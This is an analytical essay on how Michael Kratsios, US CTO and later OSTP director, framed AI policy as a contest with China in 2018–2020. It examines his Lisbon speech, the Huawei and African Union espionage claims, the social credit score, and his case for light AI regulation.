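# Michael Kratsios on AI as a contest with China and authoritarian states

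## Who Michael Kratsios is and what he argued before November 2019

Michael Kratsios has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) since March 2025. He was US Chief Technology Officer (CTO) in the first Trump administration. In speeches and articles from 2019 and 2020, he presented American policy on artificial intelligence as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, chiefly China.

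Kratsios joined the White House in 2017 as deputy CTO and deputy assistant to the president. On 1 August 2019 the Senate confirmed him as an associate director of OSTP (Congressional Record, 2019), which made him the country's fourth CTO, according to an official biography on Argonne National Laboratory's site. From 2020 he was also acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering, overseeing the Pentagon's laboratories and its research agency, DARPA (Benton Institute, *President Trump Nominates Michael Kratsios to be Director*). After leaving government in January 2021, he became a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models (Axios, 2025). The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director on 25 March 2025 by 74 votes to 25 (White House, *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director*, 2025).

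The CTO has less power than the title suggests. President Obama created the position in 2009, as the AIP's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* notes, and Congress wrote it into law in January 2017. Under the U.S. Code, the president may designate one of OSTP's four associate directors as CTO, and associate directors perform the duties the OSTP director prescribes. The director mainly advises on science and technology in national policy, research budgets, and the coordination of agencies' research programmes. Kratsios gave the Milken Institute (2025) a similar description of OSTP, as the office that aligns policy across agencies with the president's aims.

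A CTO can advise, coordinate and speak for the United States abroad, and Kratsios led American delegations to meetings of the G7, the G20 and the OECD. He could not issue export controls, the rules that forbid or license the sale of specified goods, software or technology to foreign buyers. The Commerce Department issues those controls and keeps the Entity List of foreign organisations that may buy controlled American goods only under licence. Kratsios's speeches are good evidence of how the White House explained its policy towards China, but much weaker evidence of who made it.

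### The American AI Initiative

Kratsios spent most of 2019 explaining the American AI Initiative, the national strategy that President Trump launched by executive order on 11 February. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gives economic and national security as one reason for keeping the American lead and "shaping the global evolution of AI in a manner consistent with our Nation's values" as the other.

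The order has five principles and six objectives. Kratsios (2019), in *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum*, sorted its contents into five pillars, and the order attaches instructions to each:

1. Research. Agencies that fund AI research must treat it as a priority and report each year what they spend on it.
2. Data and computing. Agencies must look for federal data and models that outside researchers could use, and some must give AI projects more time on their high-performance computers.
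3. Fewer barriers to using AI. The White House budget office, working with OSTP, had 180 days to draft guidance on how agencies should regulate AI in the private sector (the origin of the regulatory principles of 2020). The National Institute of Standards and Technology had the same time to plan the government's part in writing technical standards.
4. Workers. Federal fellowships and training programmes must give weight to AI, with preference for American citizens where the law allows.
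5. The international environment. The United States should open foreign markets to its AI companies and keep critical AI technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

The fifth pillar contains an early version of what can be called the lead argument, that the United States should limit China's access to American technology because it must stay ahead, although the order never names China. Trump allowed the plan for the protective measures to be secret. He assigned it to his national security adviser, who was to coordinate with OSTP's director, so even here OSTP had only a supporting role.

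Critics doubted that the order would change much. Cornillie pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding* that it came with no new money. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, saw positive steps in it but told The Washington Times (2019) that a "laissez-faire approach" could overlook misuse of the technology. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in JURIST's *President Trump and the Myth of American AI* (2019) that the order was mostly rhetoric, and bad rhetoric, because presidents cannot appropriate research money. He could not tell what "American AI" meant, since French and Canadian scientists were largely responsible for the revival of machine learning. He also thought the idea of a race did practical harm. The Commerce Department was then considering limits on exporting machine learning itself, and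 Calo argued that restricting the flow of ideas makes sense only to someone who already believes AI is a contest with winners and losers.

Calo was right about the money, but he proves less about the rhetoric than he wants to. A country can have rivals in a field that foreigners helped build, and their contributions to machine learning do not settle whether a government should worry about who leads in it. His point about exports is stronger because it shows that the word "race" implies a policy.

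### China, Huawei and the language of a race

Many people in Washington already saw AI as a contest with China. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A year later the United States and China began putting tariffs on each other's goods, and the trade war was still going on when Kratsios became CTO.

The campaign against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, was older than either. The House Intelligence Committee had warned American companies against doing business with Huawei in 2012, and in August 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying its equipment. By early 2019 the administration was pressing allies to keep the company out of their fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks. Gordon Sondland, the US ambassador to the European Union, made the threat openly in a Bloomberg interview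 that TechCentral republished that February, saying that countries that went ahead with Chinese equipment might find the United States "more careful in sharing information, in transacting business". His concern was espionage, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services. Sondland argued that no customer of a Chinese supplier could be safe while the law stood. Andrus Ansip, the European Commission's vice president for digital affairs, shared the worry about the law but asked only for serious risk assessments, and each European government still made its own choice.

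In May 2019 Trump signed an order that let the government block purchases of foreign telecoms equipment on security grounds, as NTD later reported, and the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Kratsios had no visible role in either step. When senators asked him about Huawei at his confirmation hearing in July, he called the problem "extremely challenging" and said that network hardware had to come from companies the country could trust, WorkScoop (2019) reported. His answer was about supply chain security and did not mention surveillance of Chinese citizens.

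Analysts outside government were already writing about AI in similar terms. In July 2018, the RealClearPolicy op-ed *America Needs an AI Strategy. Just Ask Google* (2018) used China's plan to criticize Washington. New (2018), in *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, warned that the United States led the world in AI "but it may not be for long". A few weeks before Trump's order, Pavel, Kroenig and Kazteridis (2019), in *How to Strengthen the US Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, linked the country's economy and security to whether it could establish itself as the global leader in AI. In June, a hearing in a Senate office building devoted a panel to US–China competition in AI, according to the agenda posted by the Future of Humanity Institute (2019).

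These people used the contest to argue for different policies. In *Testimony before the United States Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation* (2019), Eric Rosenbach complained that the United States was standing by, "beholden to large technology companies", with no national strategy to protect Americans' data. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat at Kratsios's own hearing, argued for research funding. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the National Transportation Safety Board, Federal Maritime Commission* (2023), she said that China was on track to overtake the United States in research spending, yet the administration kept proposing cuts to non-defence science. Kratsios did not invent the language of a contest. He mostly used it to argue for free markets and light regulation, though those conclusions did not follow from it alone.

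### From the 2018 speeches to Paris

Kratsios was developing his view of competition with China a year before he became CTO. In a July 2018 interview with Nextgov, summarised by i360Gov, he played down China's heavier spending and said he would always bet on the American "innovation ecosystem", by which he meant federal money, private companies and universities working together in a market economy.

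The following month he added an argument about values. Google had just decided, after protests by its employees, not to renew its contract with Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Kratsios told a technology audience that if America lost its dominance, other countries would take its place, most likely ones "who do not share our basic respect for rights". He named no country in the speech, which FedScoop's *Trump administration official to tech industry* (2018) quotes at length. He was addressing Americans who had qualms about working for their own government, and his argument was that they should help because some country would lead and the alternatives to America were worse. This doesn't answer the employees' objection, because someone can agree that a rival state would use AI badly and still refuse to build a particular system for the Pentagon.

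On 11 February 2019, the day of the executive order, he published an article in WIRED supporting it. In the passage that the White House (2019) reprinted, he argued that AI should run on American ingenuity, reflect American values and benefit the American people. He discussed the order again on 28 February in a keynote at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy; CNAS's *The White House* (2019) includes the video. At this stage he presented these values as a quality of American AI and did not yet use them to criticise anyone else's.

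Kratsios added an opponent to his argument in a speech in Paris in May. He was speaking at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, shortly before it adopted a set of AI principles. Under these non-binding principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and the rule of law, and be transparent, robust and safe, with someone accountable for it. They also recommend that governments invest in research, skills and international cooperation. Forty-two countries signed them. In the transcript kept by LittleSis, a database of influential people, Kratsios called this the first time that America and "like-minded democracies" had committed to common AI principles.

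He then argued against regulation. He said governments should act on evidence of harm, and that this evidence can only come from letting people innovate first. He warned that rushing to impose "onerous and duplicative regulations" would hand the democracies' competitive edge to authoritarian governments that do not share their values. His argument holds only if regulation slows the democracies more than the authoritarian states slow themselves, and he offered no case in which that had happened. He also told his hosts that their principles called for "light touch" policy, but the OECD text asks governments for an "enabling" policy environment, which leaves room for binding rules.

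Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, thought the OECD principles were "mostly fluffy stuff" but better than no agreement, and they credited the American signature to Kratsios's influence. They also noted that the OECD does not include China. China's absence mattered less because the G20, which does include it, endorsed AI principles taken from the OECD's at a ministerial meeting in Japan in June 2019. China could evidently endorse the same language about human-centred AI, so that language alone could not distinguish China from the OECD countries.

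### The September speech

Kratsios gave his first big AI speech as CTO on 10 September 2019, at the National Press Club in Washington. The host was the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. It had just compared China, the European Union and the United States and found the United States ahead, "at least for now", as it wrote in its invitation (Center for Data Innovation, 2019).

Most of the speech compares the United States with its competitors in AI. Kratsios said the country had about 2,000 AI companies, more than twice as many as its nearest competitor, and 17 of the world's 32 AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion. American venture capital funding for AI in 2018 had been roughly double that of the closest rival, and the largest American technology companies had outspent their foreign counterparts on AI research by about six to one. He also announced that the administration had, for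 the first time, counted its non-defence AI research agency by agency, and that the total in the fiscal year 2020 budget was nearly $1 billion. Publicly known Pentagon programmes added almost another billion.

China then appears by name once, as a country "working to catch up". Kratsios objected to headlines in which China's government far outspent Washington. He called this comparing apples to oranges, because the American figure covers only research in a single year, with no "aspirational expenditures or cryptic funding mechanisms". He had a point, since the RealClearPolicy op-ed of the year before had credited China with $150 billion of "focused-research spending and military applications". China's 2017 plan does contain a figure of about that size, 1 trillion yuan, but it is a target for the size of the country's core AI industry by 2030, not a research budget.

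His own comparison deserves some of the same suspicion. He said the government had spent $1 billion on AI research in 2016, including defence, and was now spending nearly that much on non-defence research alone, which showed how fast the civilian part had grown. But if the first count by agency came in 2019, the 2016 total must have been calculated another way, and the change in method may explain part of the growth. The new figure also came from a president's budget, which Congress was free to change. As Cantwell had complained seven weeks earlier, the president's budgets proposed cutting civilian science overall.

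He turned to political systems only after all this. He said that authoritarian governments see each new technology as a means of control and use AI to watch their citizens, curb speech and violate basic rights, while the American vision rested on the rule of law and respect for rights. The passage is a few sentences long, names no country and gives no example. Kratsios then moved on to the five pillars and closed by promising to "keep winning".

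By then Kratsios had introduced nearly every part of his later case: the American lead and the need to keep it, the abuse of AI by authoritarian states, the danger of heavy regulation, and the call to like-minded allies. He had not yet connected them. He had mentioned China as a competitor and authoritarian states as abusers of AI, but had not said that China was one of those states. Nor had he made the values argument, that Chinese technology should be limited because it serves surveillance, censorship and repression. The campaign against Huawei was based on espionage and network security, and he had kept to those grounds when he spoke about the company. He combined these arguments eight weeks later, on 7 November, before a European audience in Lisbon.

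## The Lisbon speech of November 2019: its case against Chinese technology and the replies

Kratsios spoke on 7 November 2019 at Web Summit in Lisbon, one of Europe's largest technology conferences. In much of the speech he repeated familiar points, praising American innovation and arguing, as MeriTalk (2019) reported, that countries could stay true to their values without "innovation-killing regulations". But he also combined the arguments about China that he had made separately in September.

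In the speech, which Verdict quotes at length, Kratsios argued in outline that the Chinese government had built an authoritarian state by "twisting technology to put censorship over free expression". It monitored and blocked what people read online, he said, used technology to control and imprison dissidents and Uyghurs, and gave citizens a "dystopian credit score". Chinese law obliged every Chinese company to cooperate with the intelligence services, wherever it operated, so a country that bought 5G or AI from one gave Beijing access to its systems. In his view, the West had made the same mistake in 2001, when it admitted China to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in the hope that trade would liberalise the country. The result was stolen intellectual property and forced technology transfers. He concluded that Europe and America had to act together, or Chinese control of technology would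 undermine the freedom of "all citizens of the world".

Someone could accept most of this argument and still buy from Huawei. Its weakest step is the inference that because China represses people at home, foreigners who buy its technology will lose freedom too. A Portuguese customer on a Huawei network still lives under Portuguese law, and the network doesn't come with Chinese censorship. China could harm foreigners in other ways. It could spy through the equipment, or use a country's dependence on Chinese parts and engineers to discourage its government from criticizing China. It could also sell surveillance tools to governments that want to watch their own people.

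Kratsios used one phrase, "extending authoritarianism abroad", for all these dangers, but they call for different policies. The risk of espionage is a reason to keep Huawei out of European networks. If China sells cameras to a dictator, the victims are the dictator's subjects, and a European ban on Huawei does little for them.

The WTO comparison doesn't fill the gap in Kratsios's argument either. The mistake he described was expecting trade to change China's politics, but European phone companies were not buying Huawei's antennas to liberalise China. The comparison still applies as a more general warning against giving a rival access before knowing how it will use that access.

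### The measures he cited

Kratsios told the Europeans that America had already acted, and he gave three examples. Only one of them has much to do with repression.

The first was Trump's order of 15 May 2019, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*. It lets the commerce secretary prohibit a purchase of communications technology when the supplier is under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary" and the deal creates an undue risk of sabotage or some other threat to national security. The order does not name China or Huawei, and it banned no particular product. The Commerce Department had 150 days to write the rules, missed the deadline, and published a draft on 27 November, nearly three weeks after the speech.

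The next was the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up mainly of cabinet members, already reviewed foreign takeovers for risks to national security. The law extended its reviews to stakes too small to give control, if the American business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform Under FIRRMA* (2020) traces the law to worries about American technological leadership and, above all, Chinese investment in high-tech companies, although the law singles out no country.

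His remaining example was a real case of the values argument. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over abuses against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, a region in China's north-west. Twenty of them belonged to the police: the region's Public Security Bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The other eight were companies. Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang* describes their businesses:

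- Hikvision and Dahua make video surveillance equipment.
- SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu are AI firms, and all three were known for facial recognition.
- iFlytek makes voice recognition software.
- Meiya Pico specialises in forensic data analysis.
- Yixin works in nanotechnology.

The bureau would refuse licences for most goods by default, but would consider a few categories case by case, such as medical products and protection against chemical agents. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave as the reason that American technologies should not be "used to repress defenseless minority populations" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2019). The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations* (2019), thought this was the first time the bureau had used the list against companies for rights abuses that did not otherwise involve American-controlled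 goods.

This measure avoids the weak step in the speech because it does not depend on showing that Chinese technology threatens foreigners. It requires only that Chinese police are abusing people and that American suppliers should not help them. Its weakness is in the evidence, since the published rule gives one reason for all 28 listings and makes no separate case against each company. The measure was also not Kratsios's. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, votes on additions to the list, and OSTP has no seat on it.

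Huawei, Kratsios's main example of exported authoritarianism, was not among the 28. The Commerce Department had placed it under export controls in May for reasons unrelated to surveillance, chiefly alleged violations of American sanctions on Iran.

China's government said that there were no human rights issues in Xinjiang and that Washington was "manufacturing an excuse" to interfere. *Chinese Reaction to Fall 2019 U.S. AI-Related Initiatives*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected other Chinese reactions. The companies mostly played down the damage. Some commentators were more worried because Chinese AI firms relied on specialised chips from the American company Nvidia, but they also expected the listing to push China into making its own. A control justified by human rights could therefore affect who led in AI, whether or not Washington intended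 it to.

### The "dystopian credit score"

The speech is least accurate about the social credit score. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, who translates Chinese regulations, had been arguing since 2017 that foreign reports of a single score for every citizen were wrong. Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German research institute on China, came to the same view in his 2022 article *China's social credit score – untangling myth from reality*. Both describe a loose collection of official records and blacklists, kept by different agencies to make people and companies obey existing rules. Much of it deals with businesses. Some cities did experiment with points for residents, and Rongcheng, the best known, started each resident at 1,000. None of these schemes became a national score.

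The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (2020) covers the part of China's social credit system that deals with companies. It calls the belief that the system mainly gives companies scores an "oft-repeated mischaracterization". It also suggests that the system became associated with AI because Chinese officials talked loosely about "big data" and "artificial intelligence" while the police were introducing facial recognition, and outsiders conflated the two.

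Social credit can still do harm. China's courts keep a blacklist of people who have not complied with judgments, and those on it cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets. The journalist Liu Hu ended up on the list after losing a defamation case. The blacklist is coercive and officials can abuse it, but it works through court records and requires no AI.

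Kratsios didn't need the score to support his premise about repression within China, and leaving the score out would have given his listeners one less reason to distrust the rest of his case. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and found that it directed officers to investigate people for such things as using too much electricity. Scharre (2023) testified to the same commission that China had more than half of the world's one billion surveillance cameras.

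### What the intelligence law requires

Kratsios used China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 to extend his argument from the Chinese state to Chinese companies. The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks* quotes the law's central duty, to "assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". Article 7 imposes this duty and requires the help to be in accordance with law. Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights, and Article 10 allows them to work abroad as well as at home. The law does not specify whether an agency could order a company to build a secret way into a foreign customer's network.

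In 2018 Huawei gave the US Federal Communications Commission a declaration from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, which argued that Chinese law gave the state no power to make Huawei plant a backdoor and did not apply to its subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, who taught Chinese law at George Washington University, examined the declaration in 2019 and found it unconvincing. He thought Chinese courts could not stop the Communist Party and the government from getting what they wanted, and that this mattered more than the wording of the statutes.

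Clarke has the stronger argument. It helps Kratsios because it means Huawei probably couldn't refuse a serious demand, whatever Article 7 means. But the same would have been true without the 2017 law, so quoting the law adds little to his case. China's power to demand help also doesn't show that it has used that power. Kratsios also said that China now required access to all data on any server in China. Even if that is right, it doesn't apply to data on a server in Lisbon.

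A heckler at the back raised a different difficulty by shouting the name of Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed mass surveillance by America's National Security Agency in 2013. According to Business Insider's *One of Trump's top tech advisors hit out at China and Huawei* (2019), this drew the only applause of Kratsios's time on stage. Snowden had addressed the conference by video link, and Huawei had a booth there and a keynote by one of its chairmen.

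The shout bears on Kratsios's appeal to shared values, because American law can also compel companies to hand over foreigners' data, but it doesn't refute anything he said about China. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, ruling that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The United States still differs from China in that companies can fight an order in court and newspapers can print what someone like Snowden leaks. Kratsios needed to spell out these differences instead of relying on the phrase "our values."

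### The African Union's servers

His chief example of espionage came from Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, where China paid for and built the headquarters of the African Union. He said news outlets had reported that after Huawei installed equipment there, someone hacked the computer system and sent data to Shanghai "every single night for five years".

The French newspaper Le Monde had published the story in January 2018. Unnamed sources inside the AU told the paper that a technician noticed in January 2017 that the servers were busiest between midnight and 2 a.m., when they were sending their contents to Shanghai. The traffic went back to 2012, when the building opened. The AU bought new servers and turned down a Chinese offer to configure them, and a search found microphones in desks and walls. The Financial Times confirmed the hack a few days later. China's ambassador called the report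 "preposterous" (DW, *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'*, 2018), and the AU's leaders also denied it.

Huawei came into the story later, in July 2018, when Danielle Cave of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute pointed out that the company had supplied most of the building's computing equipment. New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (May 2019) reviewed the public evidence and found nothing to show that Huawei had built a backdoor or helped the spies. Nobody had explained publicly how the data got out. Chinese intelligence could have broken in without Huawei's knowledge, perhaps through ordinary flaws like the many that British inspectors had found in its code. Le Monde also reported, from Snowden's documents, that Britain's GCHQ had spied on the AU's communications in 2009 and 2010.

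Huawei called Kratsios's allegations "hypocritical and manifestly false" and said that the AU's own staff had run the system, so it had no access to the data. Huawei's conflicting descriptions of the system weaken this defence. It had told the BBC that the facilities it supplied had no storage or data transfer functions, but its own website, which Cave quoted, described putting all the AU's computing and storage in a central data centre. At a press conference on 11 November 2019, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang dismissed the story as "fake news cooked by Western media" and said that America still owed the world an explanation for its own spying.

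In December 2020, a former AU official told Reuters that Le Monde's article had been accurate, according to a report reprinted by Carrier Management (2020). Reuters had also seen an internal memo about a second breach, which Japanese researchers had helped to uncover in January 2020. Hackers were copying footage from security cameras in offices, corridors and meeting rooms. They hid the transfers among normal traffic during working hours and even stopped for lunch. The memo attributed the breach to a group known as Bronze President, and the security company Secureworks had strong evidence that the group operated from China. China denied this as well. Chan writes in *African Union headquarters hack (2020)* that it is unclear whether the two breaches are linked.

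On this evidence, China probably did spy on the African Union, and the denials from Beijing and the AU deserve little weight. Huawei's involvement has not been proven. The second breach weakens the case for focusing on suppliers, because the hacked servers were in an older complex across the road from the new Chinese-built centre. The China Global South Project's *China Accused (Again) of Spying on the African Union* argues that it hardly matters who built the headquarters, since China would have found a way in regardless. That goes a little too far, because a supplier with regular access makes spying easier, even if a determined agency can manage without one.

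The most useful detail for Kratsios is that the AU did lose some of its freedom to speak because it depended on its supplier. The former official told Reuters that the AU was unlikely to protest, because Chinese technicians kept its network running and had repaired it quickly after a power failure in June. "Attacking the Chinese, for us, it's a very bad idea," he said.

### Does China export authoritarianism?

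Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP repeated the claim in November 2025 in *The CCP’s Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights*, which accused China of working to "export authoritarianism abroad". The phrase may refer to sales of surveillance technology, which researchers have tried to measure.

Steven Feldstein published the AI Global Surveillance Index at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2019, two months before the speech. He searched public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019, to find which of 176 countries had governments using AI in "smart city" systems, facial recognition or policing, and who supplied it. At least 75 countries used such technology. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei alone supplying at least 50, and American companies supplied 32. Among advanced democracies, 51 per cent used AI surveillance, compared with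 37 per cent of closed autocracies.

Feldstein's numbers support Kratsios on the reach of Chinese suppliers, particularly Huawei. They do not support the idea that surveillance technology makes a country authoritarian, or that only China sells it. The index records whether a technology is present, but not how widely it is used or whether that use is lawful or abusive, so a court-supervised system counts the same as one that tracks dissidents. Democracies may also score higher partly because their press reports more.

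The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman addressed the question more directly in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). They compiled a database of 1,636 international AI deals with buyers in 136 countries, including 201 facial recognition export deals by China and 128 by the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to get facial recognition from China, and they bought more of it in years of domestic unrest. These countries showed no such preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technology, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to China's low prices or general trade ties.

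The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. This is the best evidence for Kratsios's claim, but it doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. A government facing protests may have decided on repression before it bought the tools. Even then, China would be doing harm by making repression easier. The study doesn't show that China has a plan to convert other countries to its system, or that a stable democracy became less free because it bought Chinese equipment.

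Kratsios could also have used a better example than the African Union. In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If the report is right, those governments were repressing their own citizens. The charge against Huawei is serious, but it was a poor reason for an audience in Lisbon to fear for its own freedom.

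### What European governments did

European governments were not persuaded in 2019. According to a Reuters report in Firstpost, *US official criticises countries accepting Chinese 5G tech* (2019), Huawei said that half of its 65 commercial 5G deals were with European customers, and an EU report on cyber threats avoided naming China or the company. Germany had ruled out a pre-emptive ban, and Britain was considering excluding Huawei from only the core of its networks, which routes traffic and manages users. Hungary and Finland also planned to use Huawei's equipment, according to 5Gradar's *Trump advisor urges EU countries to “take a stand” against Huawei* (2019).

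Most of the larger countries have since moved towards the American position. Britain gave Huawei a limited role in January 2020, but that July it banned new purchases of the company's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. New American export controls had cut Huawei off from many of its chip suppliers, and Britain's cyber security centre no longer believed it could manage the risk from the replacement parts. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in October 2020. Portugal, where Kratsios had spoken, moved in 2023 to exclude suppliers it judged high-risk. Germany agreed with its operators in July 2024 to remove Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, from 5G core networks by the end of 2026, with a 2029 deadline for the management software in the rest of the network.

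Other governments held back, and by June 2023 only ten of the EU's 27 members had used their powers to restrict high-risk suppliers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making it compulsory to remove those suppliers' equipment from mobile networks. The governments that acted mostly cited espionage, sabotage and dependence on a risky supplier. These were the older arguments of the campaign against Huawei, and they did not depend on the claim that Chinese equipment brings Chinese censorship with it.

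## 2020: AI regulation at CES and the decision to join the Global Partnership on AI

On 7 January 2020, two months after Kratsios's speech in Lisbon, the White House published a draft memo to federal agencies with ten principles for regulating AI in the private sector. The memo gave Kratsios a set of rules to recommend to Europe. He promoted it that week in an article for Bloomberg and on stage at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas. In the article he contrasted the American approach with China's, developing an argument for light regulation that he had first made in Paris the year before.

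### The ten principles

Trump's February 2019 order had called for this guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, OMB's acting director, Vought (2020), told agencies to consider public trust in AI, public participation, scientific integrity, risk, benefits and costs, flexibility, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency, safety and security, and coordination with other agencies.

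The instructions accompanying these largely uncontroversial principles discouraged new rules. Agencies were to consider a new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. They were to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, so a self-driving car that crashes less often than human drivers would count as an improvement. "It is not necessary to mitigate every foreseeable risk," Vought wrote. He also asked agencies to look at alternatives to regulation, such as guidance, pilot projects with waivers from existing rules, and voluntary standards. An agency that still wanted a rule would have to show the White House that it followed the principles, according to the OSTP press release reprinted in Wright (2020), *White House Proposes U.S. AI Regulatory Principles*.

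Comparing AI with the system it replaces is sensible, because a regulator who demands perfection can keep a worse system in use. But the draft put most of the burden of proof on agencies that wanted to regulate, without requiring anyone to justify leaving a risk alone. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* criticized the final version on similar grounds, objecting that the principles, though sound in themselves, worked as a checklist to complete before regulating. Brookings' *New White House AI principles reach beyond economic and security considerations* had been more favorable to the draft, crediting it for including public engagement, non-discrimination and transparency at all.

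The final memo, Vought's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (November 2020), came out two weeks after Trump lost the election. Vought now warned that too much precaution "could undermine America's position as the global leader in AI innovation". He also conceded that narrow, evidence-based rules could help American companies compete, and that rules which reduce accidents can build public trust. Agencies had until May 2021, when Joe Biden was president, to submit plans for following the memo. In December 2022 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University reported that 88 per cent of the agencies they examined had not published a plan.

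### What Kratsios said at CES

On 8 January Kratsios discussed the draft on stage with Nicholas Thompson, the editor of WIRED. Polit reported for MeriTalk that he warned that if the government was too heavy-handed with AI, "we end up stifling entire industries". He said that rules written now might not fit the technology in a few years, and that the government did not have all the answers and needed to hear from the public. He called it "critical" that the rules be fair to everyone they affected. Smart Cities Dive also quoted his promise that the government would be "looking out for and protecting Americans". Neither outlet reported any remark about China.

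Kratsios had drawn the contrast with China in print the day before. In the passage reprinted in the White House's *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020), he cited "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere" as one reason people were asking whether they had to choose between AI and their moral compass. He called this a "false choice". Mayer Brown's *White House Proposes Binding AI Principles for Regulators* (2020) quotes another passage, in which he said authoritarian governments had "no qualms" about helping companies deploy technology that violates basic rights. He also drew the contrast in an interview with WIRED.

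In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation*, OSTP told Europe to avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models". It said the best way to counter authoritarian uses of AI was to keep America and its partners "the global hubs of innovation".

### The warning about European rules

The European Commission published a white paper on 19 February 2020 that proposed strict requirements for "high-risk" AI. Kratsios replied the next day at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. According to Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe’s AI Principles Clumsy* (2020), he complained that the Commission "clumsily attempts to bucket" every technology as high-risk or not. He wanted a spectrum, with heavy scrutiny for some uses and little or none for many others. Drones and medical diagnostics, for example, needed different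 rules in his view.

Kratsios's criticism of the two categories was fair, but he overstated the disagreement. The Commission proposed to judge risk by sector and intended use, and he was asking for rules that were "use-based" and "sector-specific". Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software industry group, told Nextgov that it was too early to say whether the two sides would diverge, and that American authorities already had special procedures for risky products such as medical devices.

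Kratsios also warned in a Washington Post op-ed that heavy EU rules on AI could benefit China, according to Rademacher in *Kratsios Highlights Differences Between U.S. and E.U. Approaches to A.I*. Kratsios wanted Europe and America to align their rules so that the West would keep its lead.

### Does light regulation defend democratic values?

Kratsios's argument is roughly that democracies should regulate AI lightly, because heavy rules slow companies down and the country whose companies lead will shape how the world uses AI. In his view, if democracies regulate heavily, authoritarian states will have that influence instead. He told MIT Technology Review that the principles would reduce uncertainty for innovators and that the resulting innovation would help the United States counter authoritarian influence.

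There is some evidence that heavy rules slow companies down. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new apps. This is the kind of damage Kratsios had in mind, though the GDPR is a privacy law, not an AI law.

China's record is evidence against this step of the argument. Since August 2023 its government has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* describes China as catching up while combining strict safety regulation with flexible rules on innovation. In 2026 the Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* defended America's light-touch tradition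 by pointing to two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, that nearly matched the best American ones. But those models came from a country with some of the strictest AI rules in the world. Although China might have moved faster without those rules, its progress suggests that the details of a rule matter more than whether a country regulates at all.

The claim that the leader in AI shapes how others use it also has some merit. The R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* argues that China wants to export its AI stack, from chips to applications, with "the values of control and censorship embedded in it". Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a developer can carry the resulting censorship into a model that foreigners use.

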